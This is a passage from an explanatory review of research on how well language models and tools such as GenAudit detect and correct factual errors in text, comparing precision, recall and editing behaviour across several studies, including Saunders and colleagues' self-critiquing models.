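Ahmed and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on the faulty notes alone, and it chose the right sentence in 79% of them, up from 62% on the same notes in the full test. Since the notes were the same, the most likely explanation for the improvement is that the new prompt stated that each one contained an error. The paper compares the 79% with the model's 70% on the full test, but the 70% includes credit for leaving clean notes alone.

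These errors were inserted on purpose. The correction score measures similarity to a reference, so it doesn't show how many facts GPT-4.1 corrected. *Factcheck-Bench* uses real answers from language models, but it provides a clear figure only for finding errors. Wang and colleagues report that the best checker had an F1 of 0.63 on false claims, even with outside evidence. Their automatic scores for the edited answers did not match people's preferences.

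### GenAudit

Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured both finding and fixing errors with GenAudit, a research tool that compares a summary with its source document, marks unsupported words, suggests edits and highlights the relevant evidence. They trained its model, a version of Flan-UL2, on Wikipedia summaries that people had corrected. They then tested it on eight language models' summaries of news articles, doctor-patient conversations and Reddit posts. Annotators accepted or rejected each suggestion and looked for errors that the tool had missed.

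About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong. GenAudit flagged 40.4% of those, and 95.0% of its flags were right. The annotators accepted 78.2% of its suggested replacements. That percentage and the ones for each source of text are consistent with 43 acceptances out of only 55 replacements, which would give the acceptance rate a 95% interval of about 65% to 88%.

Replacements were rare because GenAudit mostly deletes. Its edits removed words equal to 1.69% of the text and added only 0.18%. The published percentages also allow a comparison with other editors per 10,000 words of summary, of which 397 were wrong:

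| Editor | Wrong words removed or replaced | Correct words removed or replaced | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAudit (Flan-UL2) | 160 | 8 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B with the same training | 139 | 169 | 16 |
| GPT-4 with four worked examples | 162 | 405 | 880 |
| FAVA | 56 | 123 | 43 |

GPT-4 and GenAudit caught nearly the same number of wrong words, but GPT-4 changed about 50 times as many correct ones. The true gap may be smaller because the annotators had seen GenAudit's suggestions but not GPT-4's, so any error that only GPT-4 caught would count as a false alarm. The test was also outside FAVA's usual setting, which is checking text against several retrieved documents.

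Krishna and colleagues raised GenAudit's recall to about 60% by making it edit whenever its model was less certain of a word, but precision fell to about 40%. Only about 18% of the extra words flagged were wrong, so the extra edits would do more harm than good for an editor like the one in the opening example. They might still be worthwhile for someone checking each suggestion by hand.

GenAudit also helped people find errors. Four users, chosen from 23 candidates for their performance, had three minutes to check each news summary. They found 62.2% of the inserted errors without the tool and 79.4% with it. This result measures recall among skilled checkers, not whether their corrections improved.

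### Judging, describing and improving

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to answer a question, judge whether an answer had a flaw, describe the flaw and write a better answer, all as separate tasks. Most of the tests used summaries of one aspect of a text. In one, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary added that it was Minecraft.

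One test compares how well a model judges flaws with how well it describes them. The model writes two answers, and researchers choose between them in two ways. The first uses the model's judgement of which answer is less likely to be flawed. The second uses the model's written criticisms, with people rating how serious each valid flaw is. If the first method selects better answers, the model can recognise flaws that it doesn't put into words.

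Yes-or-no judgments worked better than written criticisms for summaries and a logic puzzle, while written criticisms worked better for addition and reading comprehension. Larger models didn't close the gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a judge may pick up on clues other than the flaw itself, such as the writing style of a person whose answers often have problems. An editor couldn't use a correct flag based on such clues to work out what to change.

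Only larger models could use criticisms to improve their summaries. Revising from a criticism beat revising without one only when the model wrote several criticisms and used the one it rated most helpful. Choosing the best of eight revisions written without criticisms may have worked better still, so a model doesn't always need to describe a flaw to remove it. In the main comparison, the model could keep its original summary if it judged the revision worse. Without that option, small models did exceptionally badly when revising from criticisms.

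The model's criticisms also helped human checkers, who found the deliberate flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time with them and 27% without them. But most of the criticisms were about omissions, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about hallucinations.

### Knowing the fact or copying it

If someone marks "Barcelona" as wrong and a model changes it to "Miami", the model may have known where Messi plays, copied the city from a document in its prompt, or guessed. None of the experiments above can reliably distinguish these. On a four-option question, a model told that its answer is wrong has only three options left. If the error is a misplaced "never", marking the word makes the correction nearly obvious. Deleting a marked sentence requires no knowledge of the subject. Ahmed and colleagues' prompts included ten similar notes from the training data, and some may have contained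 the term GPT-4.1 needed.

A better test would mark the error and vary the evidence. The editor would get no document, then a correct one, then one altered to put Messi in Madrid. If it writes "Miami" without a document, the answer probably came from its training. If it writes "Madrid" after getting the altered one, it is copying the document. GenAudit's interface already lets users edit the source document and see how the suggestions change. Xu and colleagues compared their detector with and without a Wikipedia passage, but published results only for detecting and classifying errors, not for correcting them.

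An editor should copy from the source when its task is to make a summary match that source, but if it copies when correcting an answer about the world, it will also reproduce any mistakes in its search results.
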